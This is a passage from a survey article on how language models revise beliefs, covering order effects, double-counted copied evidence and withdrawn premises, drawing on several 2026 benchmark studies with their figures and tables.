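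*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) compares the effects of swapping reliabilities and changing the text order, using three Qwen models and 500 invented scenarios. It also tests several ways of presenting the same facts. Adding a general rule for weighing the facts affected the models' sensitivity to reliability more than laying the facts out as a ledger instead of prose. A model that ignores reliability in a plain prompt may therefore be able to use it when the prompt explains how, in which case the failure is one of performance rather than competence.

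### When order should matter

Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood ratios, and the product is the same in any order. People often violate this, giving too much weight to early evidence (primacy) or late evidence (recency), as *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) recounts. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares a language model with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from a few observations. The Gaussian process reached the same final state whatever the order of the observations, but the language model did not.

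However, order is irrelevant only if the clues concern the same state of affairs. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone moved the parcel to the other depot between the two reports. If a 9:1 report for B comes first, B has a probability of 0.9, which the possible move lowers to 0.58. A 3:1 report for A then raises A to 0.68. If the reports come in the reverse order, A ends up at 0.12. The two orders should lead to opposite answers, so a model that ignored order would be making a mistake.

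The source may also have changed. If an engineer might have repaired a scanner between two readings, the later reading deserves more weight. A witness who names one depot and then corrects herself has withdrawn her first report. Order can also be informative when somebody chose it. If a prosecutor opens with weak evidence, a juror might reasonably suspect that the rest is no better. A prompt that tests for order effects should therefore make clear that nothing moved, that the sources stayed the same and that the order was random.

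### Order effects in published tests

Recent frontier models do well on the simplest version of the test. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models ten summaries of biology experiments and asked for the probability that a hypothesis was true. One summary strongly supported the hypothesis and the other nine were neutral padding. They put the supporting summary first, fourth, seventh or last and kept the padding in the same order.

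Putting the summary first rather than later changed the odds by less than 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference indistinguishable from zero, and lowered them by about 6% for Claude Opus 5. It raised them by about 17% for the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B, but only by about 5% when that model reasoned in writing before answering.

Neutral padding doesn't contradict the clue, so we can learn little from this result about what happens when a strong clue and a weak one disagree. Igoe and colleagues paired supporting summaries with mirror-image refuting ones, but they averaged over the two orders to cancel any order effect.

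*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on conflicting evidence from trial transcripts of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how strongly each piece of evidence supported or contradicted the defendant's guilt, and human raters largely agreed with its ratings. Six models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, then acted as the court, receiving the evidence over three rounds and choosing to convict or acquit in each. The prosecution order began with the most incriminating evidence, and the defence order was the exact reverse.

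When prompted to update as a Bayesian, GPT-5 convicted in 87.0% of cases after the first round of the prosecution order and in 21.9% after the first round of the defence order. The model had seen different evidence in each order by then, so this difference isn't an order effect. The two orders contain the same evidence only after the third round, so only a difference in the final verdicts would show that order mattered.

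Cheng and colleagues report that all the models convicted significantly more often in the prosecution order, even when instructed to follow Bayes' rule, and they attribute this to primacy. They also point to sharp falls in convictions when weak evidence followed strong evidence. This second result is harder to interpret, because convictions ought to fall if the later evidence favoured the defendant, and a court with a strong primacy bias would respond less to that evidence.

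Reordering testimony can also change how the story reads. In one of the trials, Ann Griffiths accused George Gowens of taking a banknote from her and, when questioned, denied having been drunk. Her denial reads differently if it comes before the accusation. Position in the prompt and the coherence of the story therefore remain confounds, as does the possibility that a model takes the order as a choice made by one side.

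A similar pattern appears in question answering from retrieved documents. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that models given equal amounts of evidence for and against stayed closer to their prior belief when the supporting documents came first.

The largest order effect comes from medicine, but it depends heavily on how it is measured. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tested nine open-weight models on 1,050 cases drawn from published case reports. The model received one finding at a time and could either wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. They shuffled the findings that came before the point where the evidence first singled out the correct diagnosis. This changed the outcome in 29.0 to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model. Yet when a model reached that point in both orders, its probabilities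 for the ten diagnoses were nearly the same.

Much of the difference in outcomes could come from models stopping early. Qwen3 8B committed to a diagnosis before the evidence was sufficient in 99.1% of cases. A model that stops after three findings in each order has probably seen a different set each time, so it may have good reason to give two different answers. But Feng and colleagues also report substantial disagreement between paired runs that both continued until the evidence was sufficient. In those pairs, the models seem to have held similar beliefs and acted on them differently. A tester who recorded only the diagnosis would mistake this for a difference in belief.

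### Hiding the model's first answer

A subject that keeps its first answer may have weighed the new evidence and judged it too weak, or it may just be sticking to what it said. These two explanations are hard to separate in apes because apes remember what they chose. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated them in language models by editing the conversation.

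The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions about which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They computed its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. A second prompt then offered advice from another, made-up language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The first answer stayed visible in half of the conditions, and the researchers replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

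The model and the advice are the same either way, so the effect of showing the answer indicates how strongly the model sticks to what it has already written. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. With opposing advice, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. The "xx" itself doesn't seem to have disturbed the model much, since its average confidence hardly changed when there was no advice.

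The hidden condition shows how the model weighs advice when it cannot see its earlier answer. The advice's stated accuracy fixes the likelihood ratio, so Kumaran and colleagues could compare each change in confidence with the change Bayes' rule requires. Agreeing advice changed the model's confidence by about the right amount (1.1 times the Bayesian change), but opposing advice changed it by 2.6 times the Bayesian change.

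A model that is 90% sure of its answer should still be about 86% sure after receiving opposing advice that is 60% accurate. But Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 92%. Opposing advice that is 50% accurate is no better than chance and should change nothing, but Gemma usually switched when its initial confidence was below 77%, which looks like following a cue. It did take the stated accuracy into account, though, and switched more often when the accuracy was higher.

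Three further experiments narrowed down why a visible answer made the model stubborn.

- The model might simply have copied its earlier answer. The researchers gave it an easy task, deciding which of two numbers was even, and sometimes showed it a wrong answer as its own. It changed the wrong answers 74.5% of the time but its real ones only 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't just copying.
- Text in the prompt might have outweighed knowledge from training. The researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the relevant information was there. The effect was about the same size as before.
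- The model might have deferred to any answer it saw. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different language model, the effect disappeared. Another model's answer should be more informative than the model's own, if anything, so the effect is hard to justify as a response to evidence.

GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their first answers more when those answers were visible than when they were hidden. In all of these tests, the advice came after the first answer, near the end of the prompt, which may partly explain why the models gave it too much weight. Advice also carries social pressure, unlike a scanner reading.

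### Evidence that agrees or disagrees with the current answer

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, found what looks like the opposite problem. They tested nine models on conclusions that new facts can overturn, such as a general rule that turns out to have an exception. They used made-up words in place of real things so the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. After each new fact, they asked the model whether the conclusion followed and, in one type of problem, whether the fact had strengthened or weakened the case for it.

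In that type of problem, when GPT-5.1 had just answered "yes", it answered correctly 97.0% of the time if the new fact supported the conclusion, but only 3.5% of the time if the new fact defeated it. Qwen3-32B scored 97.6% and 30.7%, respectively. With extended reasoning, it scored 88.1% and 87.3%, almost eliminating the gap.

Sadhu and colleagues call the gap confirmation bias, but a model that repeated its last answer, or just preferred to say "yes", would produce the same gap without treating the two kinds of evidence differently. This is because "yes" was the correct answer after a supporting fact and the wrong one after a defeating fact. Starting conversations from "no" and then supplying a fact that makes the conclusion true would separate a preference for "yes" from a habit of repetition. Hiding the earlier answers, as Kumaran did, would then help separate repetition from a failure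 to weigh the evidence.

The order of the two questions also mattered. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion but revised its answer after only 20.3% of them. Because the model gave the label after the answer, the label might have depended on the answer, so these results don't establish that the model recognised the counterevidence and then failed to act on it.

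The researchers therefore reversed the order of the questions for six open-weight models. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy at labelling defeating facts fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. The gap between supporting and defeating facts stayed about the same for Gemma 4 31B and grew for the other five. One of those five, a Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model (which uses only part of its network for each token), had no gap in the original order and a gap of 26 percentage points in the reversed order. The researchers didn't run the reversed version on GPT-5.1 or GPT-5-mini.

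Models give opposing advice too much weight in one study and nearly ignore opposing facts in the other. The visible answers probably explain part of this difference, since they also made Gemma 3 much less likely to switch. They can't explain all of it, because Kumaran and colleagues still found that models overweighted opposing advice by a factor of two after correcting for the visible answer. The models may give more weight to an adviser who disagrees with them than to a stated fact.

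### Relevant but insufficient evidence

Feng and colleagues came closest to crossing the strength of a clue with its position. For 318 of their medical cases, they wrote a strong and a weak misleading finding that pointed to the same wrong diagnosis, and matched the two in type, direction and format. They inserted the findings early in the case, just before the evidence became sufficient, or just after. The models assigned a higher probability to the wrong diagnosis after the strong version. When inserted early, the strong version lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak version did.

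A tester hopes to find that a model responds more to stronger evidence, even when this leads to more errors. A model that reacted equally to any new finding wouldn't show this pattern. But it's hard to make a medical finding more diagnostic without also making it more striking. Strong findings might have had more effect partly because they contained words that usually appear with the wrong disease.

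*MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) focuses on clues that are noticeable but don't provide enough evidence to change a belief. In one story, Noor believes that a pitcher contains oat milk. Tasting almond in the foam gives her enough evidence to change her mind, but seeing a carton of almond milk nearby does not, because the milk in the pitcher may not have come from that carton. Three annotators judged the clues in the full set of 2,415 items to be sufficient, relevant but insufficient, or irrelevant.

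The 18 models were much better at accepting sufficient clues than at rejecting insufficient ones. The difference was 69 percentage points for GPT-4o, and 46 points even for MiniMax-M2.5, which was the most accurate on the basic yes-or-no question. The models rejected irrelevant clues more reliably than insufficient ones, so they weren't predicting a change every time. In sets of clues that shared the same story, belief, event and sense, models judged both the sufficient and the irrelevant clue correctly 47.4% of the time, but both the sufficient and the insufficient clue only 26.7% of the time.

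The wording of the clues may have helped or misled the models. A simple classifier given only a clue's text could tell sufficient clues from insufficient ones with 67.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It may have relied on real differences in strength or on patterns introduced by the language models that drafted the clues. The stories did matter, since MiniMax-M2.5's accuracy on the yes-or-no question fell by 30 points without them.

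A bigger problem for studying belief revision is that the question was about Noor. A model might predict that she would jump to a conclusion on seeing the carton, even if the model itself would not draw that conclusion from it. Three graduate students answered about 94% of the same questions correctly overall, so the intended reading is clear enough to people, but the models may have read the questions differently.

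The yes-or-no format also hides smaller changes in belief. When the models could choose among several beliefs after an insufficient clue, they said Noor held the new belief 49.4% of the time and that she was uncertain another 25.9% of the time. Chan and colleagues count uncertainty as an error, though they acknowledge that an insufficient clue may reasonably lower her confidence.

A tester could avoid both problems by giving the model the evidence directly and asking for its own probability. Suppose the tester tells the model that the odds are 9:1 that the pitcher holds oat milk rather than almond milk, and that a carton of almond milk is twice as likely to be nearby when the pitcher holds almond milk as when it holds oat milk. If the tester then adds that there is such a carton nearby, the model should lower its probability of oat milk from 0.90 to 0.82 and still answer oat milk.

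## Separating new evidence from repeated evidence

Even a strong clue adds nothing if the subject has already had it. In the fourth chimpanzee experiment, the animals switched boxes more often after a new sound than after a repeated rattle, but the new sound also meant more food, which may have been why they switched. A text version of the test can avoid this problem. A model that follows cues will respond to every mention of an answer, while one that weighs evidence will respond only if the mention adds information. A tester can arrange the messages so that these two kinds of model reach opposite answers.

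Suppose again that a parcel is equally likely to be in depot A or depot B. Drivers who look for it report the right depot 80% of the time, so one report favours the depot it names by 4:1. One driver reports A, and a faulty messaging system delivers her report three times. Two other drivers, who looked separately, each report B. The three copies should count as one report, so the evidence is 4 for A and 4 × 4 = 16 for B. The odds for A are 4:16, a probability of 0.2. A model that counts every copy as a separate report gets 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 for A, so its odds are 64:16, a probability of 0.8.

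The fault in the messaging system matters because the copies would be additional evidence if a dispatcher had resent only the reports she had checked.

A model could also choose B because it counts sources instead of messages, or because it distrusts whichever side has more messages. Two more versions can detect these shortcuts. In one, three different drivers report A. In the other, a single driver's report again arrives three times, but she is right 96% of the time. Her report therefore favours A by 24:1 and outweighs the two reports for B.

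| Rule | Three copies of one 80% report for A | Three independent 80% reports for A | Three copies of one 96% report for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the messages | A | A | A |
| Count the sources | B | A | B |
| Choose the side with fewer messages | B | B | B |
| Bayesian weighing | B (0.8) | A (0.8) | A (0.6) |

### Copies under different names

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked four models whether each of 80 invented, false news claims was true. The claims were about people who don't exist, so the models couldn't judge them from what they had learned in training. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table gives the share they accepted after reading different sets of reports.

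| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
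| Three copies, with a table of their origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

Copies from different outlets had a large effect on the two smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so the test can't show much about how copies affect it. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant.

Three copies from one outlet had no more effect on Llama than a single report, so it wasn't simply responding to the number of mentions. It seems to have responded to the number of outlets, while phi4 responded to both repetition and outlets. Neither cue is a good sign of independent reporting. In a sample of 200,000 real news articles, Metales and colleagues found that about 19% had a near-copy from another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. A reader who sees the same sentences in three newspapers should suspect a common origin,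 even without a note saying so.

Copies had less effect when they contradicted something the model knew. Three copies raised phi4's acceptance of false claims about familiar facts from 7% to 24%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%.

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) also found that repetition from a single speaker had little effect. They gave nine open-weight models arithmetic problems with a proposed answer from a software tool, the user or both. The models largely discounted an exact repeat of the tool's message. A second message from the other source did have an effect, but it was 39 to 71% smaller than that of the first message.

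Bayes' rule would give the second message its full weight if the two messages were independent. But a user who gives the same number as a calculator may well have read it off the calculator, so it is reasonable to give the second message somewhat less weight. The tester would have to say where the user got the number before treating this discount as an error.

### Length, number of records and wording

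Adding copies also makes the prompt longer, which can change the answer by itself. Llama accepted 71% of the false claims after three copies but only 44% after ten. Prompt length, rather than the extra repetition, may explain most of this drop, because Llama accepted 40% when Metales and colleagues put three copies among seven reports about other things. Length can't explain phi4's result, since that model accepted 93% with the unrelated reports and 50% with ten copies, although some of its answers to the longer prompts were cut off before giving a verdict.

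The number of separate records in the prompt is another possible cue. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, isolated it by changing the boundaries between records without changing the words. They took four 40-word passages supporting one answer to a disputed question and presented them as either one record or four. The passages came from the same document in one set of trials and from four separate sources in the other. They measured how much probability the model gave to the supported answer compared with its opposite.

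Splitting one document into four records raised that share by 10 to 33 percentage points across four open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. Merging four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. For Qwen3-8B, each effect was about 25 points. Record boundaries influenced that model about as much when they were misleading as when they were accurate.

Liu and colleagues then matched the format more closely. Both versions had six numbered slots, the same headers and exactly the same length, and differed only in whether the 160 words filled one slot or four. The effect was in the same direction as before in all 16 comparisons. A comparison of copied and independent evidence therefore needs to keep the record boundaries the same, as well as the length.

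It's less clear that the models made a mistake. A reader given four records of unknown origin might sensibly guess that they come from more than one source. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can always recover which records share a source from the text alone, because different groupings can produce the same text. More text from one source can also be new evidence. When Liu and colleagues expanded a single record from 40 words to 160 by adding passages from the same document, the supported answer gained 3 to 30 points. Those passages contained additional content, so giving them no weight would have been wrong.

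Differences in wording are similarly ambiguous. They are some evidence of separate reporting, but a newspaper or a language model can easily rewrite a single story. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 100% of false claims after three differently worded reports, compared with 76% after three copies. When Metales and colleagues added a note that the reports were rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell to 36%, while phi4's stayed at 99%.

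### Noticing a shared origin and using it

A model may count the same evidence twice because it fails to identify that two reports share an origin, or because it identifies this but doesn't use it. *What Counts as Evidence?* distinguishes these causes by asking the model about the origins of the reports in one conversation and about the disputed fact in another. Its scenarios also separate three changes that ordinary repetition mixes: repeating a report, having a second speaker relay the same observation, and giving the second speaker a separate observation.

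The table shows how accurately five of the 13 models identified the origins, and how many percentage points each change moved their choices.

| Model | Questions about origins answered correctly | Repeat the report | Add a speaker with the same observation | Give that speaker a separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
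| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.4% | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

All five models responded most to the separate observation, the only one of the three changes that clearly adds evidence. This shows that newer models don't merely count speakers when the prompt states where each report came from. Claude Opus 4.7 still gave some weight to plain repetition, while repetition moved GPT-6 Sol in the opposite direction, perhaps because it treated the repeat as suspicious.

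But how much the models used this information depended heavily on what else was in the prompt. In another part of the same benchmark, the researchers also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence. There, making the reports independent moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points, Qwen3.8-27B's by 0.4 and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.7. GPT-6 Sol's choices depended almost entirely on the track records. Qwen3.8-27B had answered every question about the reports' origins correctly, but its choices barely depended on either the origins or the track records.

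These scenarios have no single correct answer, so a tester can use them to measure how much a shared origin influenced a model, but not to judge whether that amount was right. To judge that, the tester has to specify exactly how the reports depend on each other.

### Reports that are only partly dependent

Two reports from one source can be partly independent. Suppose three clerks each read the same thermometer and write down whether the room is too hot. The thermometer may be wrong, which would mislead all three, and each clerk may also misread it. The second and third notes help to correct a clerk's misreading, so they should get some weight, but less than readings from two more thermometers would.

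In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) used problems with this structure. Each problem had two sources with three reports apiece, and every report was right 65% of the time. They varied how much of the error came from the shared source, and measured dependence as the correlation between two reports from the same source being correct, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always right or wrong together). The table gives the weight of three agreeing reports from one source, and the probability they produce from starting odds of 1:1.

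| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The prompt included all the numbers needed to calculate the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability on all but one or two of 2,976 problems. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. Even when the reports were fully dependent, it counted three of them as about 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna mostly repeated the starting probability from the prompt.

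Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, so the gap may reflect that setting as much as the models. The near-perfect scores show only that Opus and Sol can do the calculation when the prompt lays it out. In a follow-up with 998 of the problems, Shao and colleagues replaced the numbers for dependence with verbal descriptions of four levels. Opus matched the exact probability on 319 problems and Sol on 435. They could hardly be expected to match it every time without the numbers, but both still gave agreeing reports less weight when the dependence was stronger.

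A model that ignores all evidence will also ignore copies, so it will appear to discount them correctly. To avoid this problem, Shao and colleagues took 240 problems and replaced one report with a new report from the same source, an exact copy or a paraphrase. Opus and Sol updated by the right amount for the new report and treated copies and paraphrases almost identically. Haiku updated 1.2 to 2.8 times as much as it should have for the new report. Luna showed no reliable response to the new report, so its indifference to copies does not show whether it recognises redundancy.

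### A rule in the prompt

A developer worried about double counting might instruct the model to count each source once. If a tester gives the same instruction, the test may show only whether the model follows it.

Shao and colleagues added an instruction to use the earliest report from each source and ignore the rest. This policy is correct when the reports are fully dependent, but it discards evidence when they are independent and merely share a source label. With independent reports, Opus and Sol followed the instruction on all 744 problems, and their typical error (the square root of the average squared difference from the exact probability) rose from almost zero to 0.21.

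Haiku also followed the instruction on 727 of the 744 problems with independent reports and 729 of the 744 with fully dependent ones. Its typical error rose from 0.12 to 0.21 on the independent problems and fell from 0.18 to 0.03 on the dependent ones. Luna gave the answer the rule required on only 165 of the independent problems, and on 164 of these that answer was just the starting probability. Yet its answers improved slightly. How well a model obeys a rule against double counting is therefore a poor guide to how well it weighs evidence.

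A less prescriptive note did almost no harm. It explained that copies and rewordings add no information, while different original reports from one source may add some, and it let the model decide how to weigh the reports.

The note in the news experiment stated a fact, that the reports were reprints, but it also added that "they are one source", which is close to an instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded just as strongly to the table of origins, which gave only the facts, so it wasn't merely following an instruction. But it overcorrected. If three copies count as one report, it should have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did after one report, but it accepted almost none. The forced choice between true and false probably exaggerates this overcorrection. When Metales and colleagues also allowed "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 89% of the claims after one report and for all of them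 after three copies with the note.

Shao and colleagues describe a similar overcorrection in *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares models' answers with an exact Bayesian calculation. Statements about sources reduced the effect of documents that were in fact distinct by 0.04 to 0.12 on a log-odds scale. This change is small, lowering a probability of 0.80 to 0.78 at most, but it is in the wrong direction. In a test that includes only copies, the same reduction would look like an improvement.

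### Advisers that share the model's errors

A model's own first answer can also be one of the dependent sources. If a second model with similar training gives the same answer, both may have made the same mistake. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that larger and more accurate language models make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different developers.

Kawada and Kellis give the example of a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. Suppose a model is deciding between those two answers, and the calculator is right 80% of the time. If the calculator's errors are spread evenly over ten wrong values, it would report 137 with probability 0.8 if 137 were correct and 0.02 if 127 were, a likelihood ratio of 40:1. If its wrong answer is always 137, the second probability rises to 0.2 and the ratio falls to 4:1. An adviser that makes the same mistake as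 the model therefore provides much weaker confirmation than an equally accurate adviser whose errors are spread out.

Kawada and Kellis found that models were especially likely to accept their own characteristic errors. Gemma 4 31B accepted its most common wrong answer 65% of the time when the prompt proposed it, compared with 6% for other wrong answers matched for size and last digit. Bayes' rule could explain this without double counting, because a subject should be easier to persuade of something it already thinks likely. A tester could check for double counting by stating how the adviser's errors are distributed while keeping its overall accuracy the same. A model that weighs the evidence should give less weight to agreement when the adviser tends to make the same mistake as the model.

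The model also has to rely on the prompt for any claim that two sources are independent. Kawada and Kellis point out that anyone who can write the text can imitate a trusted origin. In their experiments, all nine models accepted a wrong answer more often when the user attributed it to a calculator than when the user stated it as a belief, with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. But in the news experiment, a false note that the copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance in any of the four models. The copies' identical wording may have made the note hard to believe, or the models may already have been treating the copies as separate reports.

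## Withdrawing the grounds for a belief

A model may also learn that a report it counted as evidence was uninformative. Suppose that in the parcel problem the scanner North (90% accurate) reports depot A and South (75% accurate) reports depot B. As before, the odds for A are 9:3, a probability of 0.75, so the model should answer A. It then reads in a maintenance note that North's sensor had no power that day and that the depot it displayed was random. North's report was equally likely wherever the parcel was, so its likelihood ratio falls to 1. Only South's report now counts, which lowers the odds for A to 1:3, a probability of 0.25, and the model should switch to B.

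The note is an undermining defeater. It removes the reason to trust the display without showing that the display is wrong, since a random display still names the right depot half the time. The chimpanzees that saw a stone come out of the rattling box may have concluded that the box held no food. In text, a tester can guard against the equivalent conclusion by stating that the parcel could still be in A.

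A model might switch to B without understanding the note, either because it changes its answer after any bad news about North or because it does so whenever it gets a message and then the same question again. To check for this, the tester needs an equally striking message that leaves the evidence intact, such as a note saying that North's casing cracked that morning and a technician replaced it without disturbing the sensor. The probability of A should then stay at 0.75. This control serves the same purpose as the leaf in the chimpanzee experiment.

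A model could pass that control and still drop an answer whenever any of the evidence for it is withdrawn. The tester therefore also needs a case in which other evidence for the answer remains. If South had also reported A, the odds for A would be 27:1 (a probability of 0.96) before the note about the power failure and 3:1 (0.75) after it. The model should become less confident but keep its answer.

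If North's report was the only evidence, withdrawing it returns the probability to 0.5, and a forced choice between the depots doesn't show whether the model has updated. The tester then has to ask for a probability or allow the answer "can't tell".

### Reasons about reasons

Before the chimpanzee experiments, Schleihauf worked on similar questions with children, who can be given a defeater in words. *How children revise their beliefs in light of reasons* (2022) reports three studies. In the first, with 58 children in Germany, four- and five-year-olds distinguished good reasons from bad ones, but three-year-olds did not. In the second, with 131 children in Germany, four- and five-year-olds considered both how strong the evidence for their first belief was and how good the reasons for an alternative were.

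The third study, with 80 American four- and five-year-olds, used "meta-reasons", or reasons about reasons. The children formed a belief from some evidence, heard a remark about that evidence, and then got evidence for an alternative. According to a summary by Blakey and colleagues, the children were more likely to change their minds if the remark suggested that their reason for the belief was unjustified than if it supported that reason. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they found the effect by trying many analyses.

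However, a confirming remark can itself strengthen a child's belief. Suppose her first reason favours the belief by 3:1 and the later evidence favours the alternative by 4:1. After an irrelevant remark, the odds are 3:4 and she should change her mind. A confirming remark might strengthen the first reason to 9:1, so she should keep her belief, while an undermining remark would reduce it to 1:1, so she should change her mind. The two groups would differ only because of the confirming remark. A third group that heard an irrelevant remark would reveal this. The other control would be a group of children with two good reasons, only one of which the remark undermined.

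Children in this study received the defeater directly. They may find it harder to work out from experience that an informant is unreliable. *Reflective belief revision before the age of reason* (Blakey, Dow and colleagues, 2026) tested this, with mixed results.

### Earlier tests with language models

Belief-R (Bryan Wilie and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model additional premises and checks whether it revises its conclusion when it should and keeps it otherwise, but it never removes a premise. Two later tests do. ReviseQA (2025) removes premises only when the answer should change, and in DeltaLogic (2026) the right answer is always "Unknown" once a supporting premise is removed. A model could therefore get all of these removals right by giving up its answer whenever a premise is removed.

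*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, KAIST, South Korea, November 2026) makes this comparison and adds the missing case, in which a piece of supporting evidence is withdrawn but the answer should stay the same.

### A candidate who loses priority

The simplest task is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. The prompt lists three candidates with different scores and gives one of them priority. After the model names its choice, a second message withdraws the statement about priority and repeats the question, with the earlier conversation still visible.

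In half of the 2,000 test prompts, the priority candidate also has the highest score and should still win. In the other half, Park and colleagues swapped that score with another candidate's, so the answer should change. The withdrawal message is the same in both halves, so a model has to use the scores to tell the halves apart.

Ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters got almost every answer right before the withdrawal. Afterwards, when they answered without reasoning first, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same.

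Suppose a model assumes that a retraction always requires a new answer, and picks the best of the other two candidates. It would get every case right where the answer should change, but fail every case where it should stay the same. A tester who used only the first kind of case would have seen a score of 93.1% and concluded that the models handle withdrawn evidence well.

The 46.7% average also combines models that behave very differently. The table shows results for six of the ten models, with and without a short written reason before the answer.

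| Model | Should change | Should stay | Should change, with reasoning | Should stay, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.9% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.6% | 5.4% | 95.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 17.1% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.8% | 61.7% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.8% | 91.1% | 81.5% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Mean of all ten | 93.1% | 46.7% | 91.8% | 74.5% |

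Without reasoning, OLMo 3 did almost exactly what the rule predicts. It wasn't just picking any other candidate, because that would have been right only about half the time in the changing cases. Model size can't fully explain the differences between models, since the smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept far more correct answers than Qwen3 14B.

Reasoning almost eliminated the problem for Qwen3 14B but hardly helped Mistral. With reasoning, Gemma 3 4B had the opposite problem and tended to keep its first answer whether or not it should. It would have scored as well as Qwen3 14B on a test that included only cases where the model should keep its first answer.

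The models' written reasons suggest what some of them got wrong. In one staying case, candidate S had 837 points and candidate X had 774. After S lost priority, Gemma 3 12B and 27B chose X as having "the highest score at 774", apparently because they had removed S from the comparison as well as removing its priority. Qwen3 14B and 32B kept S in the comparison and chose correctly. Park and colleagues selected this example because many models failed it, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is. The task's wording may have contributed to the confusion, since "withdraw" is also the usual word for a candidate leaving a contest. A version that said "S no longer has priority but is still a candidate" would show how much of the failure depends on that word.

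### Movement reports and logic puzzles

Park and colleagues also adapted three existing benchmarks. The bAbI problems ask where people are. If Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden, withdrawing the report about the kitchen should leave the answer as the garden, while withdrawing the report about the garden should change it to the kitchen. FOLIO and ProofWriter are logic puzzles. In one ProofWriter example, Anne is both blue and kind, and all blue people and all kind people are quiet. Withdrawing the fact that Anne is blue should not change the conclusion that she is quiet, because she is still kind.

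These examples include both controls that a test of undermining needs. The report about the kitchen didn't support the answer, so withdrawing it is like revealing the leaf. In the Anne example, the answer loses one of its two supports. Park and colleagues count both as cases where the answer should stay the same, so their averages don't show which kind is harder for models.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Should change | Should stay | Should change, with reasoning | Should stay, with reasoning |
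|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | 76.1% | 56.4% | 64.5% | 80.1% | 79.8% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 81.3% | 30.9% | 80.9% | 53.5% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 42.3% | 28.6% | 58.4% | 41.2% |

The models often got these problems wrong before anything was withdrawn, so the low scores in the staying cases are only partly due to the withdrawal. On FOLIO, the effect of the withdrawal is closer to the 32-point drop from the initial accuracy.

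Another weakness of the changing cases on FOLIO is that the right answer after the withdrawal is always "Unknown", so a model that says "Unknown" too readily gets credit even if it also said "Unknown" at the start. Gemma 3 4B answered 42.0% of the FOLIO questions correctly at first, then got 89.8% of the changing cases and 7.2% of the staying cases right. In the bAbI changing cases, the model has to name a particular earlier location, so abandoning the old answer isn't enough. The models did slightly worse on these than on the bAbI staying cases.

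### Instructions and training

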